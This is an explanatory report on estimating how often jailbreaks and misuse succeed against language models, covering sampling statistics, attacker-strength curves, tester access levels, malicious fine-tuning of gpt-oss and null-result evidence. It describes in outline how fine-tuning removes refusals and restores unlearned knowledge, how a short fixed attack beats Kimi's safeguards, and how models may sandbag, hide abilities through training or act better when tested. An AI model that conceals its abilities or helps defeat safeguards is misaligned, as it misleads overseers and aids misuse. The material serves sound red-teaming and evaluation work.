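A developer with full access to a model can avoid some of the extrapolation by measuring very small values of p. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model so that it gives harmful answers more readily, sample from it, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If 40% of the altered model's answers are harmful and each is 4,000 times less likely under the original, p is 0.4/4,000, or 0.0001. They could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answer.

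Repeated sampling can reveal harmful responses that a model's most likely answer doesn't show. When Angell and colleagues took only the most likely answer from Llama 3.1 8B, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 undisguised requests. When they drew 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, extend this kind of measurement to events as rare as one in a billion, but only on small models and for outputs whose true probability they could check by other means.

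Both methods give the value of p for one fixed input. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change p by several orders of magnitude, so the value for one wording is weak evidence about the value for the next wording an attacker tries.

### When p does not stay fixed

The forecasts based on repeated tries assume that each try is independent and has the same probability p of success. Repeating an identical prompt can violate this assumption. When Hughes and colleagues set the models to always choose the most likely next word, sending the unaltered request 500 times worked hardly better than sending it once, because the answers barely changed.

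Repeated tries of the same variation of a request are also correlated. Hughes and colleagues found that a variation that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. Suppose that 5% of variations work 20% of the time and the others never work, so the average success rate is 1% per try. An attacker who tries 100 different variations once each has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance falls to 37% with ten variations tried ten times each, and to 5% with one variation tried 100 times. A red team that mostly repeats the same prompts would therefore underestimate an attacker who keeps changing them.

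Account bans reduce the number of attempts an attacker can make. If each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success and each failure has a 1% chance of getting the account banned, the attacker succeeds before the ban only about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for 10,000 unrestricted attempts. Success takes about 100 accounts on average, or about $1,000 at $10 per account, so the cost of the attack depends more on the price of new accounts than on the price of queries.

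Patches lower p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If p starts at 0.0001 and retraining halves it after every 1,000 attempts, the attacker's total chance of success never exceeds about 18%. A forecast that assumed an unpatched system would put that chance near 100% after millions of attempts. But the 18% limit holds only if the patches keep working against an attacker who sees them and adjusts, which needs testing.

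### Grading errors multiply too

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to a judge's mistakes. Suppose no attack works, but the judge wrongly marks 0.1% of answers as harmful. After 1,000 tries on each request, 63% of the requests will appear broken, and after 10,000 nearly all will.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 answer each of 50 harmful requests 100 times. The success rate was 100% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. It was 50% when scored by a language model that also judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

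Judging errors affect the hardest requests most. In Biroli's run of 10,000 variations on the smaller Qwen model, one automatic judge counted at least 90 successes for each of the 400 requests. When a second judge had to agree, 39 requests had no successes. A human audit found that only 14% of the answers the first judge flagged were harmful, compared with 88% of those both judges flagged.

Checking results by hand can also distort the curve. Hughes and colleagues stopped attacking a request once the automatic judge reported a success, then reclassified it as a failure if a person disagreed. More attempts might have succeeded on some of those requests, so the procedure caused part of the levelling off at high numbers of attempts.

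### A different method has a different curve

Even with perfect grading and a known tail, these forecasts cover only more attempts drawn from the same process. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who learn from earlier replies, and Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt. More draws in FAR.AI's random search against Grok 4.5 would have given a more precise estimate of the search's success rate, but would not have revealed that experts combining the same techniques could be about 12 times as successful.

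## Can tests with weaker attackers predict what stronger ones will do?

The rest of the gap exists because later attackers may be more skilled than the red team or have more access to the system. To account for this, developers can test attackers of several strengths, fit a curve to the results and extend it to stronger attackers. They can also give the testers advantages that no real attacker will have, such as access to the model's weights, and treat their results as an upper bound on what real attackers can achieve.

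### A curve of attacker strength

Attacker skill is easier to study with language models than with people, because researchers can have models of different ability attack the same target in the same way. Across more than 500 attacker-target pairs, in which the attacking models imitated human red teamers, more capable attackers succeeded more often. Success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Attackers with higher scores on the social science questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, also tended to succeed more often, so skill at persuasion may matter as well as general ability.

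A logistic curve is a simple way to describe such a pattern. If s is the attack success rate, A the attacker's capability and T the target's on the same scale, then

ln(s / (1 − s)) = a + b × (A − T).

The constant a sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable, and b sets how fast the odds of success change with the gap between them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a is zero, so an attacker equal to its target succeeds half the time, and that each point of capability multiplies the attacker's odds by 4. A red team two points below its target then has odds of 1 to 16 and succeeds on 5.9% of requests. An attacker one point above the target is three points stronger than the red team, so its odds are 64 times as high, or 4 to 1, and its success rate is 80%. But suppose the developer has measured only the red team's 5.9%, and a point might multiply the odds by anything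 from 2 to 8. This fairly modest uncertainty about b makes the forecast for the stronger attacker nearly useless, because it now runs from 33% to 97%.

The curve implies a problem for human red teams if each new model is one point more capable than the last, the human testers don't improve, and real attackers use the newest model to write their attacks.

| Release | Success rate of the human red team | Success rate of an attacker using the newest model |
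|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 20% | 50% |
| Third | 5.9% | 50% |
| Fourth | 1.5% | 50% |

If a red team kept using an outdated assistant, its reports would show the system becoming much safer, even though anyone with an up-to-date assistant could attack it as easily as before. A falling success rate is therefore weak evidence of better safeguards unless the testers' tools have kept pace with the target.

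Before extending a curve like this, a developer can check it by leaving out the strongest available attacker, fitting the curve to the others, and comparing the forecast with what the strongest attacker achieves. The error gives some idea of how much to trust the curve when extending it a similar distance. The check is worth repeating on an unchanged copy of the system whenever a better attacking model comes out.

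### What capability leaves out

FAR.AI's tests suggest that a target model's capability is not a good indicator of its resistance to attack, although a curve based on capability assumes that it is. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* covers four leading models, and the likely cost of a universal jailbreak was more than 240 times higher for the two that withstood the tests than for the least resistant one. The developers had put different safeguards on their models, which probably explains the gap better than general ability does.

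The attack method can also matter more than the attacker's ability. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% under one short, fixed attack. That multiplies the odds of success by up to about 55,000, and copying the attack takes no special talent. A curve fitted to results from one set of attack styles can't predict such a jump, even if the results cover many attackers of different strengths.

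Layered safeguards make prediction harder because attackers can have many kinds of access to them. *STACK* (2025), a paper on attacking such systems, distinguishes attackers who can query each layer separately from attackers who must send everything through the whole system but can still tell how individual layers reacted. Attackers may also see either a classifier's exact score or only its yes-or-no decision. Across several layers, these possibilities combine into a very large number of threat models, and a curve measured under one need not hold under another. *STACK* also considers attackers who build their own imitation of the system, use its scores to develop an attack, and then try that attack on the real system. These attackers can get some of the benefit of inside access without having it.

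### Levels of access

Giving testers extra access removes the need to know the slope of any curve. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and *Frontier AI Auditing*, both from January 2026, describe the access testers might receive.

| Level | What the tester can use |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only |
| Grey-box | Some internals as well, such as the probabilities of possible next words or parts of the model's internal activity |
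| White-box | All weights and internal activity, and the architecture |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation and logs |

The first three levels are cumulative, and the fourth is separate from them. The papers classify two of the most useful kinds of access differently. One is access to a helpful-only model, a version without the training to refuse. *Expanding External Access* counts this as black-box access, since the tester still only sends questions and reads answers, while *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it as outside-the-box. The other is permission to fine-tune, or train the model further on the tester's own data. *Expanding External Access* puts this under grey-box, and *Frontier AI Auditing* puts it under outside-the-box. Readers therefore can't learn much from the label "grey-box test" unless the developer also lists what the testers had.

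According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers decide how much access outside testers get, and often give them only the black-box access that a paying customer has. These testers have no advantage over a real attacker to make up for what they miss.

### When does extra access give a valid bound?

Let C_ext be the lowest expected cost of an attack with the extra access, and let C_test be the cost of the cheapest attack that the testers found with it. An ideal attacker could ignore the extra access, so it never hurts them, and C_ext ≤ C*. The testers aren't ideal attackers, so C_ext ≤ C_test. A safety case requires C_test ≤ C*, but these two inequalities don't imply that.

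Giving testers generous access makes their estimate err on the safe side only if the access reduces the effort an attack takes by a larger factor than the testers miss the best attack by. If the access reduces the effort the best attack takes by a factor of 8 (3 bits) and the testers miss that attack by a factor of 4 (2 bits), they will report half of C*, and the safety case errs on the safe side. If they miss it by a factor of 32 (5 bits), they will report four times C*, and the developer will believe that the system is safer than it is.

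Access to a model's internals may help a tester very little if the winning attack depends on another skill, such as inventing a story that persuades the model to answer. In the 2025 re-test of twelve language-model defences, gradient methods, which use a model's internals, proved unreliable on text, while contestants who could only type prompts beat every challenge.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed gives a firmer bound, but on the harm an attacker could get from the model rather than on how hard the safeguards are to beat. If a helpful-only model can't complete a dangerous task, a jailbroken version of the ordinary model is unlikely to complete it either, because jailbreaks get past refusals but don't normally add knowledge. The bound assumes that the testers got the helpful-only model to perform at its best.

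### The same models at several levels of access

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared attacks that use only prompts with attacks that alter the model. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model, to try to remove its knowledge of biology with possible dangerous uses. Saving eight versions per method and adding one published model gave them 65 models. They tested each against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which changed the model's weights or its internal activity.

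The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the removed knowledge for the original model and the best version from four of the methods. Random guessing would give about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
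| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

A red team limited to prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all of the knowledge. But fine-tuning restored most of it within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. TAR was the most resistant, but it also impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. A harder test used a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept from most of the research team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. On the other five, testers who could retrain the target would still have underestimated an attacker limited to prompts. That rate, about one in thirteen, is a rough guide at best, because most of the 65 are successive versions of the same few models and all of them descend from one small Llama.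 The original Llama is a further exception, with prompts reaching 75% and tampering 71%. It had unlearned nothing, so fine-tuning had no lost knowledge to restore.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Nearly every model failed under fine-tuning, so a company whose attackers will never modify the weights learns little about which of its safeguards would hold against prompts. Milder tampering is better for forecasting prompt attacks, though strong tampering is better for setting a cautious upper bound. The effects of disturbing a model's internal activity, pruning its weights or training it on harmless text all correlated with the success of prompt attacks. When Che and colleagues used four other attacks to predict the worst prompt attack on each model, including tampering among the four raised the correlation slightly, from 0.77 to 0.83.

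### OpenAI's attempt at a worst case

Any attacker can fine-tune a model with open weights, so testing with fine-tuning doesn't exaggerate the threat. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers therefore fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

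They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could do a lot of further training but could not build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it on a mixture of public and internal data and taught it to search the web while working. They added a set of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, because the model lagged furthest behind human experts at finding such errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

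The researchers used OpenAI's own "High" level as their standard. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so the researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals for biology.

| Test | Result for the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Long answers on stages of a biological attack | Above the expert baseline of about 20%; the released model scored about 0% because it refused |
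| Errors in laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below the expert baseline of 54% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point above o3 |
| Four outside biology tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit | About level with o3 on average |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Slight gain, within the margin of error, and below o3 |
| Simulated networks to break into | 0% without hints |

The training helped much more in biology, where most of the gain came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In cybersecurity the original model had never refused, and browsing rarely helped. The model mostly failed because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early, and more practice on puzzles did not fix these problems. Apart from repeated attempts, other techniques added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that 367 tries per puzzle would raise the success rate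 on the professional set to 75%. They thought that many tries would be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working offline but would deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI released the model after its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that, even with this training, the model did not reach High in either field (OpenAI, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

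### How much of the worst case did it cover?

The study is much stronger evidence than the refusal rates that developers had usually published with open models. But it comes from one team using one method, and Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their tools were basic, and their training data were small and had gaps, including no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. An attacker could also add back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before training. It is somewhat reassuring that o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not filtered this way, did about as well on the biology tests.

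METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR counts eight. METR's main complaint was that OpenAI had not published what a model must score to count as High. OpenAI replied that it had preregistered internal thresholds but did not share them. The missing thresholds matter because o3 was already above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, falling short only on the one about protocol errors. The fine-tuned model scored mostly below o3, but without the thresholds readers can't work out how much stronger an attack would have had to be to change the decision.

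METR's review was also limited to recommendations that were feasible within 14 business days, and it excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own purposes and then publishes the weights, giving a much more capable model to people who could never have trained it themselves. No one outside OpenAI repeated the experiment. OpenAI says the fine-tuning took so many resources that it asked outsiders to review the work instead. A review of the methods might reveal a better way to train the model that OpenAI's team had overlooked, but a second team starting from scratch would have had a better chance of finding it.

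The comparison with other open models has a different weakness. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so they underestimated what those models could do at worst. This error is cautious because it makes gpt-oss appear to add more to what attackers already have than it does. But the comparison does not measure total risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that if every developer shows only that its model is slightly more capable than the last open release, a series of small increases can pass the danger level even though no single developer made a large one.

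Later work has not settled how much safety margin to leave for stronger attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that open models need a different margin, because most safeguards that a company runs on its own servers disappear once the weights are public, and notes that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to such models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls the field of misuse testing methodologically immature, partly because developers reveal too little for outsiders to compare tests. A company can withdraw a hosted model when attacks improve, but it can't recall downloaded weights, which stay exposed to later attacks. Tests that use the fine-tuning methods of 2025 therefore only bound what attackers could do that year.

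### Abilities that a first test misses

The released gpt-oss scored 0% on questions about biological attacks, which reflected its unwillingness to answer. After further training to stop it from refusing and to improve its skill, it beat the experts. A low score on any capability test may also reflect refusals, a bad prompt, missing tools or too few tries. METR therefore asked OpenAI to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability. Only failures due to lack of ability support an argument that the model lacks a dangerous skill.

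To measure how well testers can uncover a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose ability they already know. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes the two usual ways to make one. Researchers either instruct the model to do badly and give it a reason to, or train it to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password. They then test which techniques recover the full score without the password. Fine-tuning on a few correct answers is the most common technique, and a strong one.

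The results also depend on how testers use their access. *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 benchmark, found that prompting and fine-tuning could reveal hidden abilities but that steering, which means editing the model's internal activity while it runs, could not, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026). The 2026 paper changed how and where to make the edit, and steering then did as well as fine-tuning on password-locked models. White-box testers who tried steering in 2025 and found nothing would have had enough access but lacked the right method. However, an edit developed on a model trained to hide its ability did not work on a model that had only been told to hide it, so success against one kind of concealment doesn't guarantee success against the other.

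A model may have dangerous knowledge that never appears in its answers, so BioRiskEval, Scale AI's set of tests for open models built for biology, uses probing as well as fine-tuning. A probe is a small program that tries to read this knowledge directly from the model's hidden layers.

Fine-tuning can fail as well if the model works against it. *Exploration Hacking*, a 2026 paper that simulates OpenAI's biology set-up, examines whether a model that recognises such a test could hide its ability throughout training. Reinforcement learning strengthens only the answers a model tries, so it can't reward a good answer that the model never tries. Training on correct demonstrations avoids this problem, but the red team may be unable to supply them for a skill beyond its own.

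## What does a red team that finds nothing prove?

The forecasts based on repeated attempts and on weaker attackers start with attacks that sometimes work. Many red teams report a null result, meaning no attack succeeded, and the developer then wants to know how high the true success rate could still be. Simple statistics can answer this for a long series of independent attempts, but real red teams rarely test that way.

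### Zero successes in n tries

Let p again be the chance that a single try works. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which n independent tries would all fail only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the bound is 0.57%, or one request in 174.

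The bound applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test. If only one odd kind of request gets through, and the test almost never includes it while attackers send little else, the success rate will be close to zero in the test and close to 100% for attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues make the distribution of the attacker's goals part of the threat model, so every success rate refers to a specific distribution. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular test sets resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 messages from real users. Those messages represent ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the test prompts differ from real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

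Anthropic's jailbreak tests of 2025 give a sense of scale. If each of the 183 people who failed to find a universal jailbreak in the prototype counts as one try, the upper bound is 1.6% per person. At that rate, about 230 of the 13,960 people who tried the later public demonstration would have found one, and in fact one entry did. But at the demonstration's rate, a group of 183 would have found nothing about 99% of the time, so the first result was nearly certain even if a universal jailbreak existed. (The two systems differed, so the comparison is rough.)

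### How far should a clean result change a belief?

Kaur measures the weight of a null result by comparing two hypotheses, that the system is unsafe and that it is acceptable. Let q1 be the chance that one run of the test finds harm in an unsafe system, and q0 the chance that it finds harm in an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of n clean runs is

Λ = [(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n.

The new odds that the system is unsafe are the prior odds multiplied by Λ. Kaur also expresses the evidence in bits, where one bit halves the odds.

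For a fixed list of prompts, q1 and q0 are the rates of harmful answers. Kaur mostly compares a rate with half that rate. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, Λ is 0.07, so someone who thought the system was 50% likely to be unsafe would lower that to 7% after a clean result. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, Λ is 0.77 and the probability falls only to 44%. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer, because an unsafe system would probably have passed too.

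The table gives the number of independent prompts, all with harmless answers, that each standard of evidence requires.

| Standard | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the system is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Give an unsafe system less than a 5% chance of passing | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
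| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as the most that a developer could run. A clean result of that size halves the odds only if the unsafe rate is above

ln 2 / (100,000 × 0.5) ≈ 1.4 × 10^−5,

or about one in 72,000. For rarer harms, no benchmark within the budget can do even that, and the developer needs another kind of evidence. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below the boundary, because nobody has measured those rates well. The boundary also depends on the comparison. If an acceptable system never gave a harmful answer at all, it would be half as high, which is a small change on this scale.

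Under these hypotheses, a single failure can even be reassuring. An unsafe system with a 1% failure rate should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, and an acceptable system with a 0.5% rate should give between two and three. Seeing only one harmful answer therefore cuts the odds that the system is unsafe to about a seventh of what they were. This reasoning applies to claims about average rates. If the claim is that a model cannot produce some output at all, one reproduced example refutes it.

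### One campaign is one try

A skilled team can provide far more evidence than a list of prompts. Suppose a team's campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the likelihood ratio Λ is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.17 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. A benchmark testing for a failure rate of 0.1% against one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts, all without a failure, to provide as much evidence.

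The weight of a clean result depends on the difference between the two chances, not on the team's success rate. If the team would break 90% of unsafe systems but also 85% of acceptable ones, five clean campaigns provide only 2.92 bits of evidence. Attack success rates alone don't show this because they leave out q0.

Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial. When an expert sends a hundred prompts and adjusts each one to the last reply, the prompts are not independent, because a wrong idea at the start may spoil all of them. Multiplying the 3.17 bits by 100 would give 317 bits, an absurd degree of certainty. A second trial requires starting again without shared notes, and with different people or at least a different random seed.

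Fixed lists have a milder form of the problem. Authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. If groups have m prompts and the correlation within a group is ρ, the effective sample size is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If AdvBench's 520 prompts fall into groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modeling the clustering itself to get a formal bound.

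In its 2023 report on Claude 2, Anthropic counted four harmful results among 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic had drawn five answers to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so the rate per answer, which is the rate that matters to users, is unknown.

### Testing the testers

Nobody can calculate q1 from a null result. To measure it, a developer can have the red team attack positive controls, which are systems known to be breakable, under the same conditions as the real system. If the developer assumed a q1 of 0.9 but the team breaks only 30% of the controls, then with q0 at 0.1, a clean campaign provides 0.36 bits of evidence instead of 3.17. Testing only a few controls leaves q1 very uncertain. If the team breaks nine out of ten, the 95% interval for q1 starts at about 55%, and at that value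 a clean campaign provides only one bit. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured something close to both rates for AI code reviewers. They collected 265 real changes to software such as Firefox, each of which had introduced a known flaw, and paired every change with a repaired version. Eight AI reviewers found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. On the repaired versions, the AI judge never credited a reviewer with finding the flaw that had been removed, so q0 is about zero by that judge's standard. If the best reviewer doesn't report a given flaw, that is about 2.2 bits of evidence that the flaw is absent, compared with 0.6 bits for the worst. A looser judge would have counted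 68% of the misses as finds, because the reviewer had pointed to a file containing the flaw but explained the flaw wrongly.

A red team's success on other targets can serve as an informal control for its failure on one. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, according to curl's lead developer. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* (2026) notes that Firefox and the security company Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite pattern. Because Mythos found flaws in other software, its near-failure on curl is better evidence of curl's security than the same result from an untested tool. Similarly, Anthropic's failure to improve attacks on unstructured lattices is better evidence of their security because it had succeeded with structured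 ones. CIRG gave that failure weight partly because other results in the same work strengthened the theory behind unstructured systems.

Kaur's framework, whose mathematics Kaur traces to a 1983 medical paper, has limits. The chances of 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrations, not measurements of any red team, and the harm rates in the sample-size table are assumptions. Measuring q0 is harder than measuring q1 because it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptable, though a cautious developer can use an upper bound on q0 instead. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would make the testers seem more capable than they are against the real target. It is also unknown whether adaptive attacks can expose rare harms with far fewer tries than the formulas for fixed lists require.

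### Estimating what nobody has found

When testers do find flaws, how often they find the same ones again is a clue to how many they missed. Ecologists reason the same way about species. If they catch many species of insect only once, they can expect to find more with further sampling, but if nearly every species has turned up repeatedly, few are probably left to find. Marcel Böhme applied this idea to fuzzing, which means feeding software millions of generated inputs to try to make it crash.

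After n observations, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next one belongs to a new kind is about f1/n, where f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, ran a fuzzer on an image-reading library and counted each route through the code as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 routes had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 × 10^−6. After another 12 hours, it was 8 × 10^−7.

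No input had caused a crash. A first crash would count as a new kind, so the Good–Turing figure is also an estimated ceiling on the chance that the next input causes one. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a much lower ceiling after 12 hours, about 5 × 10^−8. The Good–Turing figure is more useful as an estimate of how much new behaviour the search is still uncovering.

A related formula estimates how many kinds remain unseen:

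((n − 1)/n) × f1² / (2 × f2),

where f2 is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. At 12 hours f2 was 70, so the formula gave about 1,430 unseen routes on top of the 4,944 already found. After a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 routes and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early total of about 6,370 was roughly 18% too high.

Fuzzers build on inputs that reach new code, which can make forecasts of their coverage inaccurate. Ten minutes into one run, a fuzzer had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme's method predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% after five more minutes, but it reached 83.3%. Böhme also stresses that the estimates hold only for inputs that this fuzzer could generate. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) adds that they hold only for flaws that the checking software can recognise. That software may flag a memory error but miss an input that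 gives an attacker extra privileges.

For jailbreaks, someone first has to decide what counts as a kind. Suppose a red team has 200 successful jailbreaks, all worded differently. If each wording is its own kind, f1/n is 100%, which means the next success is expected to be a new kind. If the team sorts them by technique and only two techniques appear exactly once, the estimate is 1%. Both figures are correct, but the first is about new wordings and the second is about new techniques. The second is more useful to a developer whose patches block techniques, but it depends on how the team sorts the jailbreaks.

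### Two teams and the flaws neither found

Capture–recapture needs only two searches. Ecologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch carries marks. Suppose one red team finds 20 flaws and a second, working separately, finds 15, with 5 in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's flaws. If it found a quarter of all flaws, its 15 imply a total of

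20 × 15 / 5 = 60.

Together the teams found 30 different flaws, which leaves 30 of an estimated 60 unseen. The estimated total depends heavily on how many flaws both teams found. It would be 100 if they had 3 in common and about 38 if they had 8.

The formula assumes that the second team is as likely to find a flaw the first team found as any other flaw. This assumption fails if the teams think alike or if some flaws are easy for everyone to find. Suppose there are 130 flaws, 10 easy and 120 hard. The first team finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, or 8 + 12 = 20. The second finds half of the easy ones and a twelfth of the hard ones, or 5 + 10 = 15. On average they share 4 easy flaws and 1 hard one. The counts are again 20, 15 and 5, and the formula again gives 60, but 100 flaws remain unseen instead of 30. If the teams instead divide the work between them, the formula overestimates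 the total, because they will have few finds in common however thorough they are.

Planted weaknesses can take the place of the first team. If a developer hides 10 weaknesses in a test copy and the red team finds 7 of them along with 14 real ones, the estimated number of real weaknesses is 14/0.7 = 20, so about six remain unfound. This works only if the planted weaknesses are as hard to find as the real ones. *Mutation Analysis* (2022), which proposes planted faults for judging fuzzers, uses the number that survive testing only to rank programs by their remaining defects, not to count those defects.

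### How often do separate searchers find the same flaw?

Researchers can measure such overlap using software companies' records, including those of bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, examined more than 2,600 mostly serious flaws and found that more than one person had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Earlier studies had found rates between 4.6% and just under 8%. Few people report a flaw after the company has published a fix, so these rates miss most later rediscoveries.

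The length of that period makes a large difference. RAND, an American research institute, studied software flaws that attackers could use before the software's makers knew of them. CyberScoop reports that others had discovered about 5.7% of a given stock of these flaws after one year and 40% after 14 years. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a set of slides by Ablon, one of the RAND researchers, gives their average life expectancy as 6.9 years. A working attack can therefore stay private for years while public tests keep finding nothing.

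AI tools have made some overlaps much more common. Willy Tarreau, who handles security reports for the Linux kernel, says duplicates now arrive daily, "something that never happened before" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Greg KH (2026) reports in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that different groups send the kernel's developers the same flaw within the few days it takes to fix it. Valsorda (2026) concludes in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that attackers no longer need to wait for a published report, because they can ask their own model.

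Different models, however, may find very different flaws. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, describes a test in which the security company Echo ran three models on the same three pieces of software. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 possible flaws remained. Only one model found 100 of them, two models found 20, and all three found one. If we treat the models as three samples, Böhme's formula gives (2/3) × 100²/(2 × 20), or about 167 flaws that none of them found. This estimate is fragile, partly because any remaining false alarm is likely to come from only one model. If 30 of the 100 flaws found by one model were false alarms, the estimate would fall to about 82.

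Models can share blind spots even when their findings overlap little. In Yang and colleagues' test of eight code reviewers, the best four each found about three quarters of the 265 flaws. If their misses were independent, those four together would have missed about one flaw, but even all eight together missed 23. Because the total number of flaws was known, this is direct evidence that some flaws are hard for every current model, which makes capture–recapture estimates too low.

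### Attackers do not sample like testers

All these estimates assume that the next search will sample flaws in the same way as the earlier ones, but an attacker may search differently. Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence agency can combine several minor flaws into a working attack, while a less capable group may have to wait for a flaw it can use immediately. Attackers also begin after the developer has fixed what the red team found, so they spend all their effort on the remaining flaws. Nor can we tell from an estimate of 30 unseen flaws whether one of them would compromise the whole system.

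More varied teams reduce the problem, though perhaps not by much. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models on 95 flaws that AI had already discovered. Four runs of the strongest model found 65, while one run from each of the four leading models found 68 on average. Forty runs across all ten models found 84. Twelve runs split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while the strongest model's 65 cost $128. But *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models 18 attempts each at six flaws linked to Mythos, and they succeeded 5, 1 and 0 times. A team of weaker models could therefore find nothing in a system where a stronger model would find flaws.

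A null result is more informative when the report states the hours, money, tools and access the team had and lists the methods it tried. These details help readers judge whether the attacker in the threat model would go further. CIRG has asked AI laboratories to publish their failed attacks on cryptography. Doing so would provide this information for ciphers.

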